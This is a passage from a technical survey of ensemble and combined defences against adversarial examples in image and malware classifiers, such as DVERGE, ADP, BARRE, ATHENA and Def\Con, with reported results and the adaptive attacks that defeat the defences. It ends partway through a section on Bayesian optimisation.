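Networks trained on the same images usually share many weaknesses, even when they start from different random parameters. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person, and that a small change to the image can overwrite. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, which helps adversarial examples transfer between them. Adversarial training pushes a network towards more robust features, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and needs larger networks to work well. Several groups therefore tried to train ordinary networks to have different weaknesses. Later work mostly started from adversarially trained networks and tried to make those differ.

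### Borrowing adversarial examples from other networks

Early adversarial training on ImageNet used one-step attacks because they are fast. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step fails to find an effective attack. This effect, called gradient masking, occurred in an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks. The network misclassified 26.6% of images under a one-step attack on its own gradients, but 36.3% when the attack used the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.

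The remedy was to take some of the attacks from other networks, which the network in training can't influence:

min over θ of E[ ½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + δₛ, y) ]

Here δₛ is a one-step attack on network s. For each batch of images, s is randomly either the network being trained or one of several already trained networks. The method produces a single network, despite its name.

Tramèr and colleagues tested training with borrowed examples on ImageNet, using a perturbation limit of 16/256 and 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Under the worst of these attacks, an undefended Inception ResNet v2 got 44.4% of images wrong. Ordinary one-step adversarial training reduced this to 34.5%, and borrowed examples reduced it to 27.0%. Error on unaltered images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. But borrowed examples gave no more protection than ordinary one-step training against white-box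 attacks with several steps.

Using more source networks made little difference to error under transferred attacks. For Inception v3, going from two pre-trained source networks to three lowered the worst error under these attacks from 34.0% to 33.4%, but raised the error under a one-step white-box attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. The researchers concluded that the main benefit came from generating attacks independently of the network being trained, and that variety among the attacks added little.

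Their network led the first round of a 2017 competition with 70 entries, and most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner averaged 95.3% accuracy over all submitted attacks but scored only 11.8% against the most effective one. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy scored at least 53.6% against every attack.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains all members of an ensemble together. It aims to make the members agree on the right class but differ in how they rank the wrong ones. An adversarial example that pushes one member towards "frog" should then be less likely to push the others towards it.

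To measure the difference, take each member's predicted probabilities, drop the right class and scale the remaining vector to length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. With K members, the loss for one image is

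Σₖ CEₖ − α H(F) − β log D

CEₖ is the cross-entropy of member k, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that member k gives to the right class. H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction F, which is larger when F spreads probability more evenly across the classes.

The method fails without the entropy term. Pang and colleagues proved that if the term's weight α is 0, the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the right class, which leaves nothing to diversify. With the entropy term, and if the number of members K divides the number of wrong classes evenly, the best solution gives each member its own set of wrong classes. For three members, ten classes and the published α = 2, their formula implies that each member gives about 59% to the right class and 14% to each of its three wrong classes. The loss therefore also makes the members less confident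 on unaltered images, much as label smoothing does.

Their CIFAR-10 test used a ten-step PGD attack on three ResNet-20 networks, with pixel changes limited to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. Robust accuracy was 6.6% with ordinary training and 30.4% with ADP. The entropy term alone reached 26.8%, so it accounted for most of the gain, although it also increased diversity indirectly. With ADP, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 93.2% to 93.4%, and training took about 10% longer. On CIFAR-100, at half the attack limit, robust accuracy rose less, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

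Each attack step was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so ten steps could move a pixel from its original value to the limit only if they all went in the same direction. Under this attack, ADP came within 2.4 points of an ensemble with PGD adversarial training, which reached 32.8%. Combining the two methods gave 36.2%. ADP's apparent robustness did not hold under a later adaptive attack.

### Turning the gradients apart

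A more direct approach is to stop the members' losses from rising in the same direction. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a gradient alignment loss, GAL, to the average cross-entropy of N members:

(1/N) Σᵢ CEᵢ + λ log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) )

The second sum runs over all pairs of members, and gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the image. The aim is to lower the largest cosine between any two gradients, but a maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, so the formula uses a smooth approximation. This approximation is loose because cosines lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is in effect closer to an average over the pairs than to a maximum. With five members there are ten pairs, and if one pair goes from perpendicular to identical while the rest stay perpendicular, the logarithm rises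 only from 2.30 to 2.46.

The penalty can push two members' gradients in opposite directions, but it can separate them less as members are added, because the average cosine between pairs of N vectors can't be less than −1/(N − 1). For five members, that minimum is −0.25. Training also stalled with the usual ReLU activation, which sets many gradient entries to zero, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

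They tested only transferred attacks, computed on a separate five-member ensemble with the same architecture and training data. These are the lowest accuracies over five attacks for their ensembles of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Borrowed adversarial examples | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
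| Borrowed examples and GAL | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Misaligned gradients helped, but borrowed adversarial examples helped much more and reduced ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. Combining the two worked best, particularly at the larger limit.

GAL compares the members' gradients only at the original image. If the gradients change quickly, two members whose gradients are perpendicular there may have similar gradients a short distance away. TRS (2021) therefore also encourages smoothness, so that the gradients change slowly as well as point in different directions (*LOTOS*, 2024). According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023), TRS penalises both the cosine similarity of the members' gradients and the length of those gradients.

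For the transfer bound behind TRS, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, give a version that allows the two networks to differ in smoothness. Suppose networks F and G both classify an image correctly, and an attacker uses F to compute a change of ℓ2 length at most ε. The probability that the change fools both is at most

ξ_F / D_F + ξ_G / D_G

where, for each network,

D = m − εB(1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − σε²

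ξ is the network's average loss on unaltered data, m is the smallest loss it would have on any wrong label, B limits the length of its gradient, and σ limits the curvature of its loss. The two networks share s, the largest cosine similarity between their gradients. The bound holds only when both values of D are positive, and so only for small changes.

For illustration, if both networks have ξ = 0.05, m = 3, εB = 1 and σε² = 0.2, the bound is 12.5% for identical gradients, 9.1% for perpendicular gradients and 5.6% for opposite gradients. Tripling the curvature while keeping the gradients perpendicular raises the bound to 14.4%, which is worse than for identical gradients on the smoother surface. This is the reason for penalising curvature as well as alignment. However, the bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it need not lower actual transfer.

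Zimmer and Karame draw the apparently opposite conclusion from the formula, that a less smooth target resists transferred attacks better. The formula alone doesn't support this, since a larger σ for the target makes D_G smaller and the bound larger. Their argument holds only if the gradient similarity falls enough to compensate. Their experiments fit that account. They trained ensembles of three networks without adversarial training and varied only the learning rate, where lower rates give less smooth networks. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 0% to 48%. But accuracy fell from 95% to 87% on unaltered images, and from 37% to 26% under Square Attack, another black-box attack, with 500 queries.

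### Training on each other's weaknesses

Prediction diversity and gradient angles measure shared weaknesses indirectly, and Yang and colleagues argue that neither measures them well. Their method, DVERGE, constructs images that expose one member's weakness and trains the other members to classify them correctly.

Take a picture of a dog, x_d, and an unrelated picture of a ship, x_s. DVERGE alters the dog until a hidden layer of member j responds to it much as it would to the ship:

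x′ⱼ = arg min over z of ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x_s)‖², with ‖z − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

where hⱼ is the output of that layer. A person still sees a dog, but member j will probably answer "ship". The other members then learn to answer "dog". Member i minimises

E[ Σ over j ≠ i of L( fᵢ(x′ⱼ), "dog" ) ]

An earlier version of the objective rewarded member i for a high loss on the label "ship". That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Training the member to predict "dog" instead removes the problem, and since x′ⱼ stays close to an ordinary dog picture, it also teaches the member to classify dogs.

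All members first train on unaltered images. In each later pass through the data, the procedure picks a hidden layer at random, makes altered images for every member, and updates each member once per batch on the images made for the others. This takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

No member trains on attacks against itself, so each can keep its own non-robust features as long as the others don't share them. This helps preserve accuracy on unaltered images. It also explains why Yang and colleagues present plain DVERGE as a defence against transferred attacks and add adversarial training when the attacker has white-box access. For plain DVERGE, they report that almost no attacks transfer between members.

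Later papers compared all these methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Deng and Mu used ensembles of eight ResNet-20s, and *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used ensembles of three. Both limited perturbations to about 8/255.

| Method | Deng and Mu, eight members | Li and colleagues, three members |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% |
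| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% |

Li and colleagues paired every method with adversarial training, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the diversity losses. The two results for TRS differ by 30 points, far more than the spread between methods in their column. The rest of the training setup can evidently matter more than the choice of diversity loss.

### Boosting robust members

Boosting trains members one after another, each concentrating on what the earlier ones get wrong. MRBoost (2022) applies the idea to robustness by trying to increase the ensemble's margin, the lead of the right class over the wrong ones. It averages the scores of all its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed BARRE for ensembles that draw one member at random instead. Its training procedure aims for the members their theory favours, equally robust and hard to fool together:

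1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next network from a copy of the latest one.
3. Attack the current random mixture, including the new network, and train the new network on the resulting images.
4. Every ten passes through the training data, recompute the probability of drawing each member.
5. After 100 passes, return to step 2 for the next member.

The attack needs to target the new network as well as the older members. Otherwise, the new network could learn to resist images made to fool the older members while remaining easy to fool in other ways. The earlier mixture BAT failed because of this weakness.

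A stronger attack didn't make for better training. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with ARC, their strongest attack on randomized ensembles, the mixture became much more robust on the training images but less robust on test images than one trained with a version of PGD. They therefore used PGD for training and ARC for testing. With ResNet-18 networks, CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255, the results were:

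| Defence | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1.1 |
| Four trained independently, one drawn | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1.1 |
| Four trained with MRBoost, one drawn | 83.13% | 51.82% | 1.1 |
| Four trained with BARRE, one drawn | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1.1 |
| Four trained with MRBoost, all averaged | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4.4 |

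BARRE matches the robustness of the averaged ensemble with a quarter of the computation, though it is 1.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. The averaged ensemble had already reached 52.15% with three members, so adding the fourth increased computation by a third with no gain.

Most of BARRE's improvement over a single network doesn't depend on its special training. Four adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting points gain 2.71 points, compared with BARRE's 3.41. Independent training provides about 70% of BARRE's gain with the smaller ResNet-20 and about 90% with MobileNetV1, a network designed for phones.

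If one change to an input could always fool every vulnerable member at once, picking a member uniformly at random would be only as robust as the average member. BARRE's members average 46.0% robust accuracy, and the ensemble gains 6.1 points because such a change doesn't always exist. Independently trained members average 48.6%, and their ensemble gains only 2.8 points for the same reason. BARRE does make its members fail on more different changes, but it loses much of the benefit by making them individually weaker, and its fourth member has a robust accuracy of only 43.1%.

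The small lead over independent training also depends on the attack. Under a version of PGD that averages the members' predicted probabilities, independent training scores higher, 54.5% to 54.1%. ARC with a random order of members lowers both scores and reverses the ranking. ARC finds more adversarial examples, so its result deserves more weight, but a stronger attack could reverse the ranking again.

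### Fine-tuning an existing ensemble

Deng and Mu take an ensemble that another method has already trained and continue from there. Their method, iGAT, attacks the averaged ensemble and assigns each resulting image to one member for further training. It usually picks a member that already gives the right class a relatively high probability. With eight members, the best-placed member receives the image about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on down to 0.4%. The loss is

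original ensemble loss + α Σᵢ CEᵢ(images assigned to member i) + β R

R applies only to images that the ensemble gets wrong. It equals −log(1 − p), where p is the highest probability that any member gives to any class. It is meant to penalise the member that is most confident in a wrong answer. But the formula as printed includes the right class, so it can also penalise a member that is confidently correct while the others are wrong.

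Giving difficult images to the members best able to handle them seems to be the right choice. When Deng and Mu applied iGAT to ADP, robust accuracy under PGD was 46.3%. Assigning the images at random instead gave 42.6%, and favouring the weakest members gave 41.3%. Removing R lowered accuracy about as much as random assignment did, to 42.3%.

The paper's claimed improvement of up to 17% is relative. ADP's accuracy under PGD rose 6.6 percentage points, from 39.6% to 46.3%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.5% to 40.4%. DVERGE, which was already stronger, gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. One of the four methods tested, CLDL, lost 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

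Collaborative ensemble adversarial training, the 2025 method of Li and colleagues, chooses its difficult images differently. In an ensemble of three, if two members disagree about an image, the third often decides the outcome. The method therefore gives such images more weight when training the third member. With x̃ for an attacked image, member a minimises

CE(fₐ(x̃), y) + λ u ‖fₐ(x) − y‖² + μ w ‖fₐ(x̃) − fₐ(x)‖²

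The middle term encourages correct answers on unaltered images, where y is a prediction with all its probability on the right class. The last term penalises the attack's effect on the prediction. The weight w is exp(μ|p_b − p_c|), where p_b and p_c are the probabilities that the other two members give to the right class of the attacked image. The weight u has the same form, with λ in place of μ and the unaltered image in place of the attacked one. With μ = 5, w is 1 when the other two members give the right class the same probability, and about 20 when one gives it 80% and the other 20%.

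An ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained this way had 85.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 51.8% under AutoAttack. FASTEN, the best earlier method in the comparison, had 81.2% and 47.7%. Adding a fourth member raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 53.2%. Swapping the two settings to λ = 5 and μ = 1 gave 89.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under AutoAttack.

Most of this lead came from the method's starting point. Before adding the new loss terms, Li and colleagues attacked the averaged ensemble and trained each member on the resulting examples with its own optimiser. This reached 56.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, 4.9 points above FASTEN. The complete loss raised accuracy to 59.3%, and the disagreement weighting that gives the method its name accounted for about 0.8 points of that gain. Li and colleagues report no such breakdown for AutoAttack. The version without the new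 terms may be the more useful discovery, since it needs no diversity loss.

### Against one larger network

Dbouk and Shanbhag use MRBoost's CIFAR-10 results to claim that one larger network can match an averaged ensemble at equal computation, and they conclude that such boosting is obsolete for anyone who needs efficiency. Their measurements of three architectures allow a rough check of this claim, since four ResNet-20s use about as many operations as one MobileNetV1, and four MobileNetV1s use about as many as one ResNet-18.

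| Data set and operations per image | Four members with MRBoost | One larger network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 0.3 billion | 46.34% | 46.22% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.1 to 1.2 billion | 49.36% | 48.72% |
| CIFAR-100, about 0.3 billion | 21.36% | 23.45% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.1 to 1.2 billion | 26.97% | 24.15% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensembles are barely ahead, and the single networks are more accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble leads in one pair and the single network in the other, by two to three points. These comparisons are inconclusive because the paired models also differ in architecture, but the results fit the claim for CIFAR-10 better than a general claim.

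The main experiments compare iGAT and collaborative training only with other ensembles. iGAT's ensemble of eight ResNet-20s uses roughly twice the computation of one MobileNetV1, yet its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 40.4%, while Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 46.2% for the single MobileNetV1 under the ARC attack. The attacks differ, and the ensemble was six percentage points more accurate on unaltered images, so part of the gap reflects a different balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

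Collaborative training gives the strongest evidence for using small networks. Its three ResNet-20s did better on both measures than Dbouk and Shanbhag's single ResNet-18, which needs several times as much computation if both papers use the standard ResNet-20. But three ResNet-20s trained with MRBoost reached only 46.1% under ARC, so much of the advantage may come from the training recipe. Training a single ResNet-18 with the same recipe as the collaborative ensemble would test this.

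With one member drawn at random for each image, an ensemble of five ResNet-20s trained with BARRE reached 47.4% on CIFAR-10, more than the single MobileNetV1, with about a quarter of the computation per image. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble reached 21.1%, compared with 23.5% for MobileNetV1. The designer also has to train and store all five networks.

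## Experiments that combine existing defences

Training ensemble members to fail on different inputs takes a lot of computation. Some researchers instead combine existing defences, which takes less, in the hope that several weak defences will together make a strong one. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether this works.

### Three small combinations

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations with an adaptive attack on each. Their attack has no fixed limit on the change to the image. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

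‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

where J is a penalty that falls as the altered image x′ gets closer to fooling the defence, and c is its weight. The outcome is a distortion, the ℓ2 length of the change with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A stronger defence should force the attacker to use a larger distortion.

The first combination, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if any two of the three predictions differ too much. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two steps should complement each other. The reported detection accuracy was 99.74%, but this was against attacks that ignored the defence. Rounding colours leaves no usable gradient, so He and colleagues took gradients from the original and smoothed versions and kept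 only images that got past the whole detector.

The second combination uses 21 classifiers for MNIST. One is trained on all ten digits. For each digit, one specialist is trained on the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another on the remaining classes. If the classifiers disagree, the system has low confidence and can reject the image. The attack targeted a random wrong digit and changed the image to reduce the summed penalties of every classifier able to output that digit, until they all agreed on it.

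The third combination joins three detectors that were not designed to work together. Two are classifiers trained to recognise adversarial examples, one from the image and one from the network's inner layers. The other checks whether the activity in the final hidden layer looks typical. The system flags an image if any detector fires. The attack treated "flagged" as an extra class and searched for a change to the image that led to any wrong answer other than "flagged".

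All three attacks worked, and those on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. The average distortions were:

| Combination | Images | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

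Every combination was harder to attack than an undefended model, but feature squeezing was little better than its own best component. Fooling the full detector took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone on MNIST, and 36% less on CIFAR-10. Adding a check shouldn't normally make a defence easier to fool, so the CIFAR-10 attack on colour reduction alone probably wasn't the best possible. All the measured distortions are upper bounds on what an attacker needs.

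He et al. call the distortions small, which describes CIFAR-10 better than MNIST. If spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.601 changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a distortion of 4.76 changes each MNIST pixel by about 43, which is easy to notice.

Transfer helps explain why combining the three detectors added so little. Adversarial examples made to evade the detector that runs on the image also evaded the hidden-layer detector 96% of the time and the inner-layer detector 43% of the time. Examples made for the hidden-layer detector transferred less often, evading the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The attacker could still evade all three at once with a distortion of 0.18, which is less than one step per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

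### Larger pools

These combinations contained few distinct defences, so it was unclear whether a much larger pool would do better. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to get many arrangements from a few parts. The defence uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it, which tends to remove noise. An autoencoder can be inserted before the classifier and after each of its layers, and for each image the defence decides at random whether to insert one at each place. With n places there are 2ⁿ arrangements, but the designer trains only n autoencoders. The paper gives an example with eight places and reports 64 arrangements, though 2⁸ is 256.

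The experiments were smaller, with three places for an autoencoder in an MNIST classifier and so eight arrangements. When Adam and colleagues attacked the arrangement with all three autoencoders, the resulting adversarial examples fooled the arrangements that included the autoencoder before the input 78% to 96% of the time, but fooled the others they tested at most 0.3% of the time. If the defence is equally likely to draw any of the eight arrangements, this one attack succeeds at least 45% of the time, compared with at most one time in eight if attacks didn't transfer. The number of arrangements is therefore a poor measure of how many different defences an attacker faces.

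Across the arrangements, the cosine of the angle between gradients had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the transfer rate. The researchers also trained pairs of networks to have perpendicular or parallel gradients, and the median transfer rate was about 17% for the perpendicular pairs and 92% for the parallel ones.

The random defence stopped most transferred attacks but failed against a direct one. Images made for the undefended network fooled it 14.0% of the time. When the researchers attacked the randomly changing network itself, 98.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 99.0% without any defence. The attack took many steps, each against a new random arrangement, so it gradually found changes that worked on all of them. Adam and colleagues expect that a network with 25 or more layers would have too many arrangements for this to work, but they didn't test that. An attacker also doesn't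 need to try every arrangement. Expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random draws, may be enough, and the number of draws it needs depends on how much the gradients vary, not on the number of arrangements.

They also added a detector that compares the classifier's answer with that of a second, differently trained network. They report that less than 7% of attacks beat both the classifier and the detector, which they calculated by subtracting the detection rate (63.5%) from the attack success rate (70.2%). This assumes that every image the detector caught had also fooled the classifier. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 6.7% to 36.5%.

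*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) has the largest pool, with 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Each member transforms the image in one way, such as rotating, blurring or compressing it, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. The ensemble averages the members' scores, takes a vote or uses one member at random. The researchers chose the transformations by hand and suggested automatic search as a next step, which others have since tried for random image transformations.

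ATHENA did well against attackers who didn't know about it. Under one such attack on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of 22 members gave an error rate of 34.6%, compared with 52.3% for a random member and 50.4% for an adversarially trained network. These rates exclude images that the undefended network got wrong before the attack. At the strongest settings of four of the six attacks, ATHENA fell behind by 2 to 4 percentage points. Its advantage was also smaller against an attacker who trained a substitute network on ATHENA's answers. At a medium attack strength, 60% of the examples made on the substitute fooled a 12-member version, compared with 72% for an undefended network attacked in the same way.

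Meng and colleagues used a greedy method to model an attacker with full knowledge. The method picks a member that still classifies the image correctly, adds a one-step change against that member, and repeats until it has fooled enough members or the total change reaches a limit. With the limit at 5% of the image's ℓ2 norm, the attack fooled the 22-member vote on 7.4% of images. At 27.5%, it succeeded on 71.8% of images and fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

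The researchers stress how long the attacks take. The stronger attack took 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as attacking the undefended network, and an attack on the 72-member MNIST ensemble took about ten minutes. These times could deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial examples, but would hardly deter someone who needs only one. The defender also has to keep all the ensemble's members in memory and run them on every input.

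The altered images also looked suspicious, and a separate detector caught 89.8% of them on MNIST. But the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Meng and colleagues adapted the detector from a hidden-layer detector that He and colleagues had bypassed three years earlier.

### Where the robustness came from

ATHENA's results could come from the number of members, the transformations themselves or a weak attack. To separate these explanations, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the 72-member MNIST pool and split it into two groups. Fourteen members use transformations that the attacker can undo exactly, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns. The other 58 use transformations that lose information, such as blurring and compression.

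If an ensemble member uses a reversible transformation, the attacker can transform the image, attack that member and then reverse the transformation. Adversarial examples made this way with PGD fooled the other members with reversible transformations about 60% of the time. Attacking only the member whose examples transferred best cut the accuracy of the 14-member majority vote from 99.7% to 16.7%. Even an attack on an ordinary network outside the ensemble cut it to 33.2%. However, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ATHENA's own PGD tests on MNIST allowed at most 0.11.

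A second attack used all the members and stopped once the change reached 30% of the image's length, about half as much as in the first attack. It works in rounds:

1. Attack each member that still answers correctly, and undo its transformation.
2. Merge the resulting changes into one.
3. Drop the members that the merged change fools.
4. Repeat until no members are left or the change reaches the limit.

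With a weighted sum in step 2, this attack again reduced the majority vote's accuracy to 16.7%. A plain average reduced it to 15.3%, but keeping the largest change at each pixel left it at 90.4%. An evaluator who tried only that last rule could have concluded that the ensemble was robust, even though the attack had access to every member and used the same gradients.

Liao and colleagues didn't use either attack on the irreversible members, because they had no way to carry a change back through a transformation that loses information. They tested these members only with images made for the undefended network. Under PGD, majority votes gave the following accuracies on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothes:

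| Members | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.2% | 9.2% |
| 14 reversible and 56 irreversible | 45.1% | 10.7% |
| 14 irreversible | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| 56 irreversible | 48.9% | 10.8% |

The number of members made almost no difference. Increasing the number of irreversible members from 14 to 56 slightly lowered accuracy on both sets. On Fashion-MNIST, every ensemble was about as accurate as random guessing among the ten classes. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that size makes a pool robust.

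The paper also concludes that the ensemble's limited robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations. That is less certain, because the paper didn't test those members against an attack designed for them. The missing gradient doesn't prevent such an attack, since Athalye and colleagues designed their smooth approximation for steps like these. Until someone tries it on the irreversible members, their 50% on MNIST is only an upper bound on their robustness, and some of it may be due to gradient masking.

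### Malware, intrusion and spam detectors

Security software often combines several models, usually to improve ordinary detection. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested whether combining models also makes the software harder to evade. Their platform contains 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences, and they applied it to five datasets on network intrusions, malware and spam. An intruder can't freely change every property of network traffic, so the platform lets an attack change some measurements, recalculates those that depend on them and leaves the rest unchanged.

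On the intrusion data, the researchers compared single models with an ensemble of neural networks, an ensemble of decision-tree models and an ensemble mixing the two. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only a detector's final answers, evaded the tree ensemble 99.7% of the time, the mixed ensemble 96.6% and the neural ensemble 65.6%. It evaded single neural networks slightly more often than the neural ensemble, at 68% to 78%. Its lowest rate was 39.8%, against logistic regression, one of the simplest models tested, but another attack evaded that model 98.4% of the time.

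An ensemble can protect against the failure of one bad model but still do worse than the best one. Another gradient-free attack evaded a single decision tree 99.7% of the time, the tree ensemble 50.9% of the time, and a random forest, which is itself a collection of decision trees, 13.7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also built what they call an adaptive attack, which mixes the changes produced by several known attacks. They set the weight of each attack using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. The tuned mixture evaded the ensembles more than half the time on every data set they tested, and its success rate was about 15 percentage points higher than that of an equally weighted mixture. In one test with four attacks, the search found the best mixture on its 19th trial, and that mixture succeeded 99.5% of the time.

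This adaptation is narrower than that of He and colleagues, who wrote a new penalty for each defence. A mixture of standard attacks may miss a weakness specific to one design, so the ensembles could be even easier to evade than they were in these tests. The same reservation applies to the defence that Zhang and colleagues recommend, which trains a detector on adversarial examples from several attacks and searches for the weights that maximise the share of inputs on which the detector withstands every attack. They report that it resists the individual attacks and their tuned mixtures, but an attacker isn't limited to methods in the platform's library.

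### Defences that undo each other

The defences combined so far all protect against adversarial examples. Real systems also need protection against model theft, corrupted training data, leaks of private data and unfair treatment of groups. In some cases, a defence against one risk cancels a defence against another.

Adding one defence to a model can undo another. For example, a company can watermark its model by training it to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a small white patch, so that it can prove ownership later. This hidden reaction is called a backdoor, and attackers also use backdoors to sabotage models. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors as a side effect, so a company that adds it may lose its watermark. A defence can also overwrite the changes that an earlier one made to the model.

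Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned these two mechanisms into a rule called Def\Con. It predicts whether two defences will conflict without training anything. The designer notes whether each defence acts on the data before training, on the training itself or on the finished model, and then works through four questions:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2, otherwise to question 3.
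2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole data set? If so, it will overwrite the earlier one and they conflict. If not, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

For a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training, the answer to question 1 is no and the answers to questions 3 and 4 are yes, so the rule predicts a conflict. An older rule of thumb, that defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages, is wrong in this case.

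Duddu and colleagues first tested both rules on eight combinations that earlier papers had measured. Def\Con was right about four of the five that worked and all three that failed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 90%, compared with 40% for the older rule. Def\Con's one error was to predict that differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example, would erase a watermark in the training data. The watermark survived because it consisted of subtle changes that looked like ordinary data.

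The researchers then measured 30 new combinations on Fashion-MNIST and a set of face photographs, comparing how each defence performed in the pair and alone. Def\Con predicted conflicts with a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 36% for the older rule. The researchers had left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining those requires changing at least one of them or training in an unusual way. Both rules predict that all ten conflict, but the experiment did not test that prediction. Def\Con also does not account for accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a combination can reduce even when both defences keep working.

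With three or more defences, Def\Con breaks the combination into pairs. If several defences act at the same stage, it searches for an order in which no neighbouring pair conflicts, treats that sequence as a single defence and checks it against the other stages. One conflict rules out the whole combination. Question 2 implies that each stage can hold only one defence that changes the whole model or data set, and that this defence must come first.

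A designer might combine a backdoor watermark in the training data, a fairness penalty during training and a tool that explains the finished model's answers. All three pairs are compatible under the properties that Duddu and colleagues assign to these defences, so Def\Con accepts the combination. If the designer replaces the fairness penalty with adversarial training, the watermark and adversarial training conflict, and Def\Con rejects the combination. The method can't detect a problem that appears only when all three defences are present, because it checks only pairs, and only for the mechanisms in its four questions.

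Def\Con doesn't settle the dispute about weak defences either, since the experiments left out pairs with the same objective. It is useful in practice because it takes almost no computation to apply. A search over defences against several risks could use it to discard combinations that are likely to conflict before training and attacking the rest, although its occasional wrong predictions would also remove some combinations that work.

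## Search experiments on image and malware classifiers

A designer still has to train and attack each combination that Def\Con accepts to find out how robust it is. This can take hours per combination, so even a long search covers only a tiny share of the possible configurations. The better search methods use earlier results to decide what to try next.

### How a search picks the next configuration

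Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the search objective and updates it after every trial:

1. Train and attack a few randomly chosen configurations.
2. Fit a model to the results. For every untried configuration, it gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty s.
3. Calculate each candidate's expected improvement on the best score so far, S*.
4. Train and attack the candidate with the largest expected improvement, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

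The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores and is less certain about configurations far from those already tried. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement is

(μ − S*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (μ − S*) / s

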